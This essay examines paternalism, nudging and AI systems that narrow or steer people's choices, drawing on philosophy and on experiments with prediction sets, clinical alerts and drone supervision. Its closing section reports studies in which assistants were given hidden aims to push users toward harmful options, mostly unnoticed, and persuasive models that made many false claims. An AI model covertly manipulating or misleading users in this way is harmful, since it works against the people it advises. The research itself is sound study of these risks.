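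An open ban also applies to everyone. A default works mainly on people who are inattentive or in a hurry, and a tax works mainly on people who are short of money. In *Against Autonomy*, Sarah Conly (2013) points out that a tax high enough to stop poorer people from buying soft drinks would still let the rich drink as much as they liked. She also discusses a 2010 proposal to stop New Yorkers from buying sweetened drinks with food stamps. When a government bans a product for everyone, people conclude that the product is bad, but a restriction only on people who receive public assistance looks like a judgment on them.

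### Two complaints about nudging

In 2014 the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* in The New York Review of Books. In his example, a nudger would have restaurants serve soft drinks in a medium cup unless the customer insisted on a large one, instead of banning large drinks. Waldron objects that this takes advantage of people's thoughtlessness, and he would rather become a better chooser. He also dislikes the division it creates between officials who know why the cup is medium and customers who merely respond to it.

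Of the two complaints, only the one about openness favours a ban. Officials have to state a ban on large cups openly and defend it, but customers learn no more about choosing well from the ban than from a medium default.

In *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, the philosopher Joseph Heath rejects Waldron's view as "Enlightenment 1.0". In his book *Enlightenment 2.0*, Heath argues that people have never reasoned well by effort alone and depend on surroundings that make clear thinking easier. If so, changing people's surroundings is part of helping them become better at choosing. This is a good defence of a booking screen that sets out the treatments clearly, but a weaker defence of a default that works only because patients don't look at it.

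Conly argues for "coercive paternalism", meaning laws, including bans, that make people do what is good for them. She calls nudging "the worst of both worlds" because a nudge that exploits people's biases doesn't respect their reasoning and doesn't reliably protect them, since they can still choose badly.

Conly's argument starts from a case in which nearly everyone would intervene. A man is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and doesn't believe the person who warns him. Conly thinks smokers are in a similar position because they know that smoking is dangerous but underestimate the danger to themselves, and so act against their own goals. About 20% of American adults smoked when she was writing, which she took as evidence that warnings and taxes don't work well enough. By 2021 the figure had fallen below 12% without a ban, which weakens her example.

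Conly argues that respecting people means treating them according to their real abilities, and that everyone reasons badly in some circumstances. This is her reply to the common objection that paternalism insults people by treating them as incompetent. Someone who plans sensible meals at home may abandon the plan when hungry in a bakery. Lawmakers therefore don't have to be wiser than other people, as long as they make the rules when they aren't facing the temptation. The rules also apply to the lawmakers themselves.

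However, Conly writes only that "I don't see that it is less respectful" to ban something than to manipulate people, not that it is more respectful. The stronger claim has to depend on bans being open, but a nudge can be open too. A hospital could preselect surgery, say that it has done so and explain why. Defaults can still work when people know about them, so an open nudge may offer much of the same honesty without removing any options.

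Conly also relies on elected legislatures to correct bad laws. A company that removes an option from its assistant may be just as open about it, but its users can't vote the decision down. They can complain or leave, but leaving is difficult if the assistant is the only way to book.

### People differ, and planners make mistakes

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Officials must rely on general assumptions, which may be false, or true of most people but not of a particular person. Mill did allow someone to stop a stranger from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn them, because the stranger presumably doesn't want to fall.

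Mill also feared that paternalistic laws would make everyone alike. Conly answers that people conform readily without the law, and that laws can work against conformity. Compulsory schooling, for example, exposes children to facts that their community may reject. But this reply doesn't address Mill's point about what officials know.

Conly's better answer is to limit which bans are acceptable. The activity must conflict with people's own long-term goals, and the ban must actually work. Its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, including psychological ones, and no other measure can work better. Conly rejects bans on unpromising marriages or careers because nobody can predict well enough who will succeed, and she notes that J. K. Rowling received twelve rejection slips.

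New York City's ban on added trans fats in restaurants, which began in 2008, passes her tests easily. A year-long campaign for voluntary change had failed, but after the ban the share of restaurants using these fats fell from 50% to less than 2%. Differences between people hardly mattered, because almost nobody has a particular taste for trans fats.

Most options suit at least some people, and a nudge lets those people keep choosing them. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says people who reject a nudge may well have good reasons, although he thinks nudgers might support a ban if the evidence for it is very strong. Conly instead expects many people who ignore a nudge to have stronger cravings or "crazier convictions" than others. She accepts that nudging might be ideal if only people with good reasons ignored it. Much of their disagreement is therefore about the factual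 question of who ignores nudges.

### A model with 1,000 people

Suppose an AI banking assistant can offer a high-interest loan to 1,000 customers. The loan would help 50 of them by 10 points each and hurt the other 950 by 4 points each. The points are invented and measure how well each customer does by their own goals. If the assistant doesn't influence anyone, all 50 customers it would help take the loan, and so do 190 of the others. The total is 50 × 10 − 190 × 4, or −260 points.

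The bank could stop offering the loan, which would bring the total to 0. Or it could keep offering it but nudge customers away, for example by listing it last. The result would then depend on whom the nudge deters.

| Influence | Suited customers who borrow | Unsuited customers who borrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 190 | −260 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nudge deters 20% of suited and 80% of unsuited borrowers | 40 | 38 | +248 |
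| Nudge deters 80% of both | 10 | 38 | −52 |
| Nudge deters 60% of suited and 30% of unsuited borrowers | 20 | 133 | −332 |

The last row shows an extreme version of Conly's worry. The unsuited borrowers are more determined than the suited ones, so the nudge mostly discourages the suited ones and does more harm than leaving everyone alone.

To find the general condition, let *r* be the share of suited borrowers whom the nudge deters, and *m* the share of unsuited borrowers:

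total = 500 × (1 − *r*) − 760 × (1 − *m*)

Here 500 is the suited borrowers' combined gain without any influence, and 760 is the unsuited borrowers' combined loss. As long as some unsuited borrowers persist, the nudge beats removal when

(1 − *r*) / (1 − *m*) > 760 / 500 = 1.52

A nudge beats removal only if suited borrowers are more than 1.52 times as likely to persist as unsuited ones. The ratios for the three nudges are 4, 1 and 0.57, so only the first beats removal. In general, the threshold is the total loss from mistaken choices divided by the total gain from good ones.

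A stronger nudge still does worse than removal if it deters both groups equally. Deterring 99% of each would leave a net loss of 2.6. Steering beats removal here only if it deters the people the loan would harm sufficiently more often than those it would help. If the gains had exceeded the losses, removal would have been worse than doing nothing. If the loan suited nobody, as with trans fats, no nudge could do better than a ban.

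The bank may also be wrong about its customers. Suppose the loan is actually right for 100 of them and wrong for 900, of whom 180 take it. The total without any influence is 1,000 − 720, or +280, and removing the loan loses all of it. A nudge that deters 80% of both groups keeps only 56, but 20 suited customers still get their loans, and the bank can learn from how its borrowers fare that it misjudged its customers. If the bank removes the loan, suited customers can't get around its mistake, and it has no new borrowers to learn from.

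Requiring an expert's approval is another way to sort people, and Conly points to prescription drugs as an example. If a human adviser approved 90% of the suited borrowers and 10% of the unsuited ones, the total would be 45 × 10 − 19 × 4, or +374, which is better than any of the nudges before counting the cost of the appointments. The restriction is also open, and rejected customers can argue with the adviser.

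### What the total leaves out

In the model, people who can't get the loan end up no better or worse off. But a ban may lead them to a substitute. Conly warns that banning cupcakes would be pointless if people ate layer cake instead. If the 190 unsuited borrowers went to another lender and lost 3 points each, removing the loan would give a total of −570, which is worse than doing nothing.

The total also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. Removal leaves 190 people better off by 4 points each and 50 people worse off by 10 points each. Those 50 made no mistake, and they might reasonably object to losing a good option so that others can't misuse it. The total also omits the loan's option value for customers who don't want it now but might need it next year.

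The score also leaves out respect. A nudge that sorts people by giving them accurate information gets the same +248 as one that sorts them by frightening the right customers with lies. We could subtract points for disrespect, but nobody knows how many. Removal would come out ahead if being nudged were just a quarter of a point worse for each of the 1,000 customers than facing an open ban.

### Not every removal is alike

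The objections to bans are much weaker when people choose the restriction themselves. In many countries, gamblers can ask betting companies to bar them for a fixed period, which is called self-exclusion. Conly says people need laws because they can't reliably bind their later selves, but self-exclusion binds them without restricting anyone else. It also avoids Mill's objection that officials don't know enough, since the gambler decides. If 100 of the 190 unsuited borrowers excluded themselves from the loan and nobody else did, the total would rise from −260 to +140. But people have to recognise their weakness in advance, and many don't.

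A temporary ban is usually easier to defend than a permanent one, because whoever imposed it can correct a mistake. But a patient may suffer permanent harm during six months without check-ups, even if the clinic later restores them. A short restriction can also prevent an irreversible mistake. For example, a clinic that requires a week's delay before non-urgent surgery removes the option of having it today, but gives patients time to reconsider. Mill thought that freedom doesn't include the right to sell oneself into slavery, because a person who does so gives up all later freedom. Similar reasoning counts against self-exclusion that a person can never end, although far less is at stake.

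Removing an option can also be justified by protecting people other than the person who loses it. A medical assistant might refuse to order antibiotics for a cold, partly because unnecessary use helps bacteria become resistant. Conly observes that stopping people from harming others doesn't imply that they misjudge their own interests, so the ban is harder to call insulting. Sunstein agrees that nudges aren't enough when people's choices harm others. In the loan example, suppose each loan also harmed other people by 12 points. Even a nudge that deterred every unsuited borrower and no suited ones would leave a total of 50 × (10 − 12), or −100, so removing the loan option would be better.

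Concealed removal is the hardest kind to defend. People who don't know that an option is gone can't look for it elsewhere or challenge the decision, so the removal has none of the advantages of an open ban. Sometimes the details need to be hidden for a good reason. For example, a search engine that removes instructions for making explosives can hardly list the pages it removed, but it can still publish the rule it follows and tell users that it has left something out.

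### Is hiding an option coercion?

If, as Raz suggested, manipulation works on people's minds and coercion on their options, hiding options might seem coercive. The philosopher Allen Wood's account of coercion offers some support for this. In *Manipulation*, a review of a collection of essays, Harrison (2015) quotes Wood's definition, under which people are coerced when they don't choose what they do, or choose it only because they have "no acceptable alternative". The definition is about the victim's situation, so it doesn't require a threat or even a coercer. In Harrison's example, a tree that falls on someone and pins them limits their freedom as much as it would if a person had pushed it.

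Marcia Baron replies that coercion without a coercer is more naturally called force. Harrison is also doubtful, because someone who crosses the road to escape a person's threats suffers a loss of dignity that a barking dog couldn't cause. Kiener's encyclopedia entry, *Coercion*, defines coercion more narrowly as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. A search engine that silently drops a page uses neither force nor threats, so it doesn't coerce anyone under this definition.

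Carroll and colleagues apply Wood's account to search engines and other recommender systems. They suggest that a system that hides some results to serve its own objectives has coercive power over users who rely on it for their options. The argument applies to patients who can book only through one assistant, but not to someone who routinely compares two search engines.

Even so, hiding an option often leaves people with more than one acceptable choice. A search engine that hides one good page may still show nine others. If the clinic's assistant leaves out the option of waiting, a patient who would accept either surgery or medication still has a choice. But a patient who can't tolerate the medication may be left with surgery or no care, and has a much stronger claim to be acting under coercion.

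Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, distinguishes prevention, which stops people from doing something, from coercion, which makes them do something unfreely. The assistant prevents both patients from waiting, but on Wood's account it coerces only the second one, and only if she has the surgery because she has no acceptable alternative.

Carroll and colleagues say that coercion leaves people's capacity to decide intact, because the victim sensibly takes the only option left. They also suggest that people who know about an influence and don't agree to it are coerced, whereas manipulation probably requires that they be unaware of it. By this test, hiding results without telling users looks more like manipulation. The system seems both to prevent users from reaching a page and to mislead them if it lets them think the list is complete.

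Whether removing an option wrongs anyone also depends on what people are entitled to. *Coercion* (Garnett, 2018) compares two pharmacists who refuse to hand over an urgently needed medicine for less than $50. One is a private seller charging a reasonable price, and the other is a public employee who is supposed to provide it free. The customer has little choice in either case, but only the public employee seems to coerce wrongfully, because the customer has a right to get the medicine free from them. Similarly, a public hospital with a duty to offer check-ups wrongs its patients by withdrawing them, while a private surgical centre that never promised check-ups may not.

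Garnett argues that coercion can be bad for people even when it doesn't wrong them. A driver who opposes the law against drink-driving, and stays sober only to avoid a fair penalty, is still subject to someone else's will. So is a patient who loses an option through an open and justified ban. The ban may treat the patient with more respect than a hidden nudge would, but it is still bad for the patient in a way that a good argument would not be.

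## What happens when AI systems restrict people's choices?

In the loan example, whether to steer customers or remove the loan depended on how people would respond, which nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Researchers have begun to test this with AI systems that remove some of a person's options. Most of the experiments come from one group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. In these experiments, people often chose better from a list that an AI had shortened, but the shorter list also caused some mistakes.

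### Choosing from what the AI allows

For *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues recruited 1,600 people to play 16,000 rounds of a game about a fire in a forest of 100 tiles, arranged in a grid. At each step, the player puts out one burning tile, and the fire may spread from the others to neighboring healthy tiles. A tile burns out after three steps if the player doesn't put it out. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire ends.

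The researchers trained an AI system on 150,000 simulated games to rate how useful it would be to put out each burning tile. Players could then click only on tiles with high ratings. The other burning tiles stayed on the map but looked faded, so players could see which options they had lost.

A number called ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1, controls how many options the system removes. The system first rescales the ratings so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It always allows the best tile, and allows any other tile if

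rating + small random boost ≥ 1 − ε

Suppose five tiles are burning, with ratings of 1, 0.95, 0.85, 0.4 and 0. Ignoring the boost, the player can choose only the first tile if ε is 0, the first two if it is 0.1, the first three if it is 0.2, and all five if it is 1. If the ratings were 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 instead, an ε of 0.1 would leave only one tile. The system therefore leaves the player more options when several tiles are nearly as good as the best than when one stands out.

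The random boost averages less than 0.01. With it, a tiny rise in ε only makes another tile more likely to become available, whereas otherwise the rise could suddenly add one. The average result therefore changes smoothly with ε, which makes the best value easier to find. The search method splits the range of ε in half, tests the midpoint of each half, drops any part that does clearly worse than the best, and then splits what remains.

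The study covered about 40 values of ε, with 400 rounds at each. When ε was 1, people played on their own and did much worse than the AI did alone. When ε was 0, they could do little except carry out the AI's choice. Several values in between gave better results than either extreme, and the best were around 0.08 to 0.12. At the best value, people did 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI alone.

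These percentages are based on the tiles lost to the fire, with slightly less weight on later losses. For every 100 tiles that people lost on their own, the AI alone would lose about 72, and people using the system about 70. Most of the improvement came from the AI. The players' judgement saved about two more tiles, probably when the options were close and the ratings weren't reliable enough to show which was better.

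This small lead over the AI was statistically significant, but the researchers seem to have picked the best range of ε from the same rounds they used to measure the lead, which tends to exaggerate it. The players were also beginners who had taken a short tutorial. An experienced player might add more to the AI's choices, or lose more from the restriction.

The experiment had no version in which the AI highlighted the best tiles but left all of them clickable, so it shows that removing options helped, but not that removing them was necessary.

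### With and without an escape option

An earlier experiment, reported in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023), directly compared removal with steering. In it, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers about what was in 1,200 images. Each image belonged to one of 16 categories, such as bear, bottle or truck, and was made hard to recognise with visual noise. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, and an image-recognition model was right 84.8% of the time.

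The model helped people by giving them a shortlist of categories. The researchers built the shortlists with conformal prediction, a method that controls how often a list leaves out the right answer. The model scores every category. To set a cutoff, the researchers looked at the scores the right categories received in 120 images with known answers. For a miss rate of 5%, for example, about 95% of those scores have to be above the cutoff. The shortlist for a new image contains every category that scores above the cutoff.

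Lists must be longer to omit the right answer less often, but longer lists make the choice harder. When the list contained the right answer, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images.

The *strict* version removed options by making people choose from the shortlist. The *lenient* version only steered people, because they could also click "Other" and choose any category.

People were more accurate with the strict version than with the lenient one at every miss rate that gave competitive results. This is surprising because the strict version guarantees some mistakes. With a 5% miss rate, nobody using it can get more than about 95% of the images right, whereas someone using the lenient version can notice that the right answer is missing and supply it.

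But people also leave shortlists that contain the right answer. Suppose the list includes the right answer for 950 of 1,000 images (these figures are invented). For the other 50, people click "Other" and find the right answer 20 times. They also click "Other" and answer wrongly for 4% of the 950, or 38 images, where they would have chosen correctly from the list. Overall, they get 18 fewer images right. To break even, they could make this mistake on no more than about 2% of the 950. As with the nudge in the loan example, leaving an option open helps only if most of the people who take it are the ones who should.

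Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer some evidence for this explanation. In the lenient version, people failed to choose a right answer that was on the list more often than they found one that was missing from it. However, some of those failures must have come from people choosing a wrong category on the list, which they could also have done in the strict version. A better test would count how many people chose an answer outside the list when they would otherwise have chosen correctly from it.

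The result also depends on how often the lists include the right answer. If the model often left it out, people would have many more chances to correct the model, and the lenient version could do better.

### People who would have been right on their own

Average accuracy can rise even though the restriction makes some people worse off. Suppose 100 people each identify one image, first alone and then with a strict shortlist, with the following invented results:

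| | Right with the shortlist | Wrong with the shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 73 | 3 |
| Wrong alone | 15 | 9 |

Accuracy rises from 76 to 88%, because the shortlist helps 15 people and harms three. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) calls the harm to those three *counterfactual*, meaning that someone who was right on their own would have been wrong using the system. If the picture shows a dog and the list offers only "cat" and "bear", even a person who recognises the dog has to give a wrong answer.

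In practice, nobody can fill in such a table, because a person who has already seen an image isn't in the same position the second time. Researchers can observe the totals of 76 and 88 but not the four numbers inside the table. Those totals are consistent with the shortlist having harmed anywhere from none to 12 people.

To get a single figure for harm, Straitouri and colleagues assume that anyone who would choose the right answer from a longer list would also choose it from a shorter one that still contained it. If so, a shortlist can harm people only by leaving out the right answer. The researchers can then estimate harm without first exposing anyone to the system, by counting how often people answering without help chose the right answer when the shortlist would have left it out.

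They use this count to limit the harm. A setting called λ (lambda) determines how long the lists are, from one category when it is 0 to all of them when it is 1. The method finds the lowest λ for which

(number of people harmed in the sample + 1) / (sample size + 1) ≤ chosen limit

With 999 sample answers and a limit of 1%, λ must be high enough that the lists would have harmed at most nine people. The extra 1 in the formula covers the case where the system also harms the next person. If the assumption holds and the new people and images resemble those in the sample, this guarantees that the expected rate of harm for a new person stays within the limit.

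Nobody can check the assumption directly, since it concerns what the same person would have done in a situation that didn't occur. Straitouri and colleagues therefore also use a weaker assumption that an experiment can test. They assume only that people are, on average, at least as accurate with a shorter list if it still contains the right answer. This gives a range for the harm instead of a single figure. In the invented example, suppose the lists left out the right answer for five people, including the three who would have been right alone. The other two were among the 24 who were wrong alone, so the remaining 22 had a list containing the right answer. The harm could then be anywhere from 3 to 25 (3 + 22) in every 100. The researchers found that the range was often wide in practice too.

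They tested the method on answers from two experiments, including the one with 2,751 people, and with five different image-recognition models. Every system that restricted people's choices caused some harm. The method usually kept the harm within the limit, but it was often too cautious, especially with small samples. Limiting harm also involved a trade-off with accuracy, because a longer list leaves out fewer right answers but makes the choice harder. When the limit was 1%, the most accurate systems exceeded it.

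Whether a small rise in accuracy is worth an extra case of harm depends on how serious the mistakes are. The measure treats every wrong answer as equally bad, but a wrong diagnosis could be much worse for one patient than for another. A limit on the average rate of harm also doesn't prevent the harm from falling mainly on one group. If the people harmed are consistently those with rare conditions, for instance, their rate could be much higher than 1% even when the average stays within a 1% limit.

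### A prescribing alert that worked too well

Hospitals have dealt with this kind of harm since before modern AI. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that the two and their colleagues began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and published in 2010. The trial's software followed a fixed rule to try to stop doctors and nurse practitioners from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed.

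Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned anyone who ordered the two drugs together, which was already the hospital's policy. In the other group, the software blocked the order and displayed an alert saying that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". Clinicians could get around the block by calling the pharmacy or entering that the antibiotic was for preventing a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, calls this a "nearly hard stop". Like the telephone call for repeat laboratory tests, it counts as strong steering.

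The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 cases in the control group where the same alert would have appeared. The alert cut the share of cases in which clinicians reordered by about half, from 86.5% to 42.8%. Strom and Schinnar write that it made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, which is the fall in the odds. The alert's effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

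The ethics board had doubted whether the trial was ethical, because the alert seemed so certain to work that it would be wrong to withhold it from the control group. About six months after the trial began, the board stopped it because the alert had interfered with the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, never received it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin for one and three days. The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed.

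The four were among only 52 patients whose orders set off the alert. A clinician could have called the pharmacy for each of the four, but for several days the result was the same as if the hospital had banned the drug.

The trial didn't establish whether the alert did more good than harm. To find out, the researchers would have had to count how many patients bled after receiving both drugs and compare that with the delays. Other alerts raise the same problem. Almost all of the 69 studies in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reported better prescribing, but one found that infections after heart surgery rose when an alert encouraged doctors to stop preventive antibiotics sooner.

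### One button or six

People may also care about having a choice even when restricting it helps them. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me a Choice*, studied this with 274 people who supervised simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each, the drone had a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind. The person then had seven seconds to choose one of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

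Everyone saw all six actions. Depending on the group, one, two, four or all six were selectable, and an apparent AI system had greyed out the rest. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out, so people with only one selectable action could fail only by doing nothing.

This group made the best decisions. They also decided faster than every other group, and found the task less demanding than people with four or six selectable actions did. The groups with two, four and six actions didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy. The study's estimates imply that people with two actions saved the drone about 48% of the time in the first round, no better than tossing a coin, while people with six saved it about 33% of the time. By the ninth round, both groups succeeded about 60% of the time.

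But people who could select only one action felt less autonomous than people in each of the other groups, and found the task less meaningful than people with two or six actions. The table gives the estimated ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for people with one and six actions.

| After round | Autonomy, one action | Autonomy, six actions | Meaningfulness, one action | Meaningfulness, six actions |
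|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.31 | 4.76 | 4.96 | 5.27 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 5.05 | 4.86 | 5.36 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 5.05 | 4.72 | 5.43 |
| 10 | 3.85 | 4.79 | 4.53 | 5.38 |

The gap in autonomy roughly doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, while the gap in meaningfulness kept growing. Ratings fell in most cases after the tenth round, when every action led to a crash. Having only one action didn't significantly affect how much people enjoyed the task, though Faas and colleagues suspect it would over weeks or months of real work.

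People felt clearly more autonomous when they had two options instead of one, but going from two to six made little or no difference. A simple count of options doesn't match this pattern, because it would treat the step from two to six as four times as large as the step from one to two.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made more accurate decisions. Each extra point on the autonomy scale went with an increase in accuracy of about five percentage points. Faas and colleagues take this as evidence that autonomy improves performance. But people rated their autonomy after learning whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more in control.

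The accuracy results would be different if the AI made mistakes, because nobody could save the drone when the AI greyed out the right action. A system that offered only one action and was right 80% of the time would still do better than people who succeeded 60% of the time on their own, but it would also cause crashes that some of them would have prevented. People might resent the restriction more after watching a crash that the greyed-out action could have prevented.

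People might also look for a way around a restriction. Faas and colleagues cite a case study of loan officers who had to enter applicants' details into an AI system and pass on its decision. The officers began to manipulate the details to influence the decision. A restriction can therefore make the AI's information less reliable, and a ten-round experiment whose participants have no access to the inputs would not reveal this.

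### When the restriction serves someone else

In all these studies, the designers removed options to help people do something they were already trying to do, such as saving trees or identifying a picture. An AI system could use the same methods to benefit its operator instead. Suppose the hospital's assistant rates treatments by revenue, giving surgery 1, medication 0.3 and waiting 0. Under the rule from the wildfire game, ignoring the random boost, patients would see only surgery if ε were 0.1, and surgery and medication if it were 0.8. The search for the best ε would find the value that made the most money. That value might leave patients some choice, but only if too many would otherwise go elsewhere.

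The experiments can't show how patients would fare under such a system. The strict shortlist did well because it usually contained the right answer, and there is no particular reason to expect that of a list based on revenue. Suppose the list contained the best option for only 600 of 1,000 people. If people used "Other" as in the earlier example, they would find the best option in 40% of the 400 bad cases, a gain of 160, and wrongly reject the list in 4% of the 600 good cases, a loss of 24. Offering "Other" would then be a large improvement, with a net gain of 136. Evidence that people do better without "Other" when the list is usually right therefore can't justify removing it from a system that serves someone else's interests.

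Counterfactual harm would also be harder to measure for treatments than in the image experiments, where the researchers knew what each picture showed. The right treatment depends partly on what the patient values, so an evaluator would need another standard, such as what well-informed patients choose when all three treatments are available. The limit on harm would be only as good as that standard, and a hospital that profited from the restriction would have little reason to choose a demanding one.

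People's feelings may not reveal the problem either. In the drone experiment, the second selectable action was always wrong, yet having it made people feel more autonomous. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices" that make no practical difference. For example, the hospital could offer surgery on Tuesday or Wednesday, and patients might feel much freer than if it offered only one date.

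A direct test would give two groups lists of the same length, one ranked by benefit to the user and the other by profit to the operator. Researchers would compare how well people in each group did by their own standards, and check whether those with the list ranked by profit noticed anything wrong. Both groups should also be able to switch to another system, which no participant in these experiments could do.

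## What happens when AI systems steer people and leave every option open?

The AI systems in the restriction experiments were all meant to help, but researchers have also tested steering by assistants that secretly worked against the people they advised. Participants could still choose any option on the screen, but many chose worse than people who got honest advice. The effects are probably smaller outside the laboratory, but a small effect on each person can still determine what a large group does.

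### Assistants with a hidden aim

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people make hypothetical decisions with help from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine. Others chose how to deal with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. The researchers gave each scenario four options, designing one to be the best and three to be harmful in different ways. The harmful products were a probable scam, one that exceeded the buyer's budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription.

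People rated all four options, talked for at least ten turns with one of three randomly assigned assistants, and then rated the options again. The neutral assistant was instructed to benefit the user. The manipulative assistant had a hidden target among the harmful options. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points if the user came to prefer the target, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. The third assistant had the same aim and a list of manipulation techniques from psychology.

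| Decision | Assistant | Switched to a harmful option | Switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% |
| Financial | Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% |
| Financial | Manipulative, with techniques | 59.6% | 4.4% |
| Emotional | Neutral | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Emotional | Manipulative | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Emotional | Manipulative, with techniques | 41.5% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. For financial decisions, its abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% instead of 61.4% for the manipulative one. The gap between the two assistants is large in both sets of figures.

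Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were more susceptible in financial decisions than in emotional ones, because they switched to harmful options more often. But people also switched more often in financial decisions when the assistant was neutral. Based on the figures in the table, the manipulative assistant increased switching by nearly the same amount in both, about 33 percentage points in financial decisions and 30 in emotional ones. People seem to have found the financial decisions harder even with honest help, or the neutral assistant may have had biases of its own.

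The list of techniques made almost no difference to what people chose, so the assistant didn't need to be taught how to manipulate. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to do harm. This is a little too strong, because the assistant without the list was also told each user's personality traits and instructed to consider the weaknesses that went with them.

Most people didn't notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those with a manipulative assistant found it helpful. In financial decisions, 13.2% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, and 28.9% did when the assistant had the list of techniques. In emotional decisions, fewer than 10% did.

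That experiment was small, with about 39 people for each combination of assistant and type of decision, and participants had no money or friendships at stake. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) used a real reward. In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive from a large catalogue, using either a search engine or a conversational assistant. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Persuasion by the assistants nearly tripled the rate at which people chose sponsored books, compared with ordinary search placement.

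The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the rest. People lost something only if they would have preferred another book. The result is still worrying for anyone whose assistant earns a commission. An assistant can talk about three books from a large catalogue and leave thousands of others available but unmentioned, so steering has much the same effect as filtering search results.

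### Political persuasion

The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. On average, those who talked with a persuasive model ended up agreeing 9.4 points more than a control group that had no such conversation.

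A ten-point shift in average agreement could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in five moved by 50. Someone who moves from 20 to 30 still disagrees, so the average shift can't be compared directly with the share of Sabour's participants who switched.

A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it was 41% more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

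Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 points more persuasive. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points, more than any psychological technique they tried. They trained a separate model to predict which of at least 12 replies would be most persuasive, and used its choice at every turn. This raised the effect of freely available models by 2.3 points and made a small model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

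Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added only 0.43 points. This counts against the fear that personalised steering, or hypernudging, will be far stronger than ordinary steering. But each model had only a short conversation to use the information, whereas a hypernudge can keep adjusting to a person for years. Even without this information, a model can respond to what the person says, which may be why a conversation is more effective than a fixed message.

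The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among those who initially disagreed. Such a system made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model pushed to produce many facts probably just gets more of them wrong. If so, an operator could remove the falsehoods and keep most of the influence. Whether the remaining influence was manipulation would depend on how the model chose its facts.

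In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change support for political candidates. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that more than 2,000 Americans talked with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the chatbot for Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In experiments in Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate shifted more, by about ten points. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, which would be 1.3 points for the Trump voters.

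People in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so openness alone didn't prevent the influence. But a reason for distrust can weaken it. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics over three rounds of conversation. It persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. But ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists and had instructions not to invent evidence, so the suspicion made people less likely to accept advice that was probably right.

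It is also unclear how many people would choose to have such conversations. The British participants had to complete only two turns to be paid but averaged seven, which suggests they found the discussion interesting. However, they had already set aside time for a survey. Hackenburg and colleagues consider people's willingness to take part the main limit on political persuasion by AI, since the long, fact-filled conversations that work best may be the hardest to get people to have.

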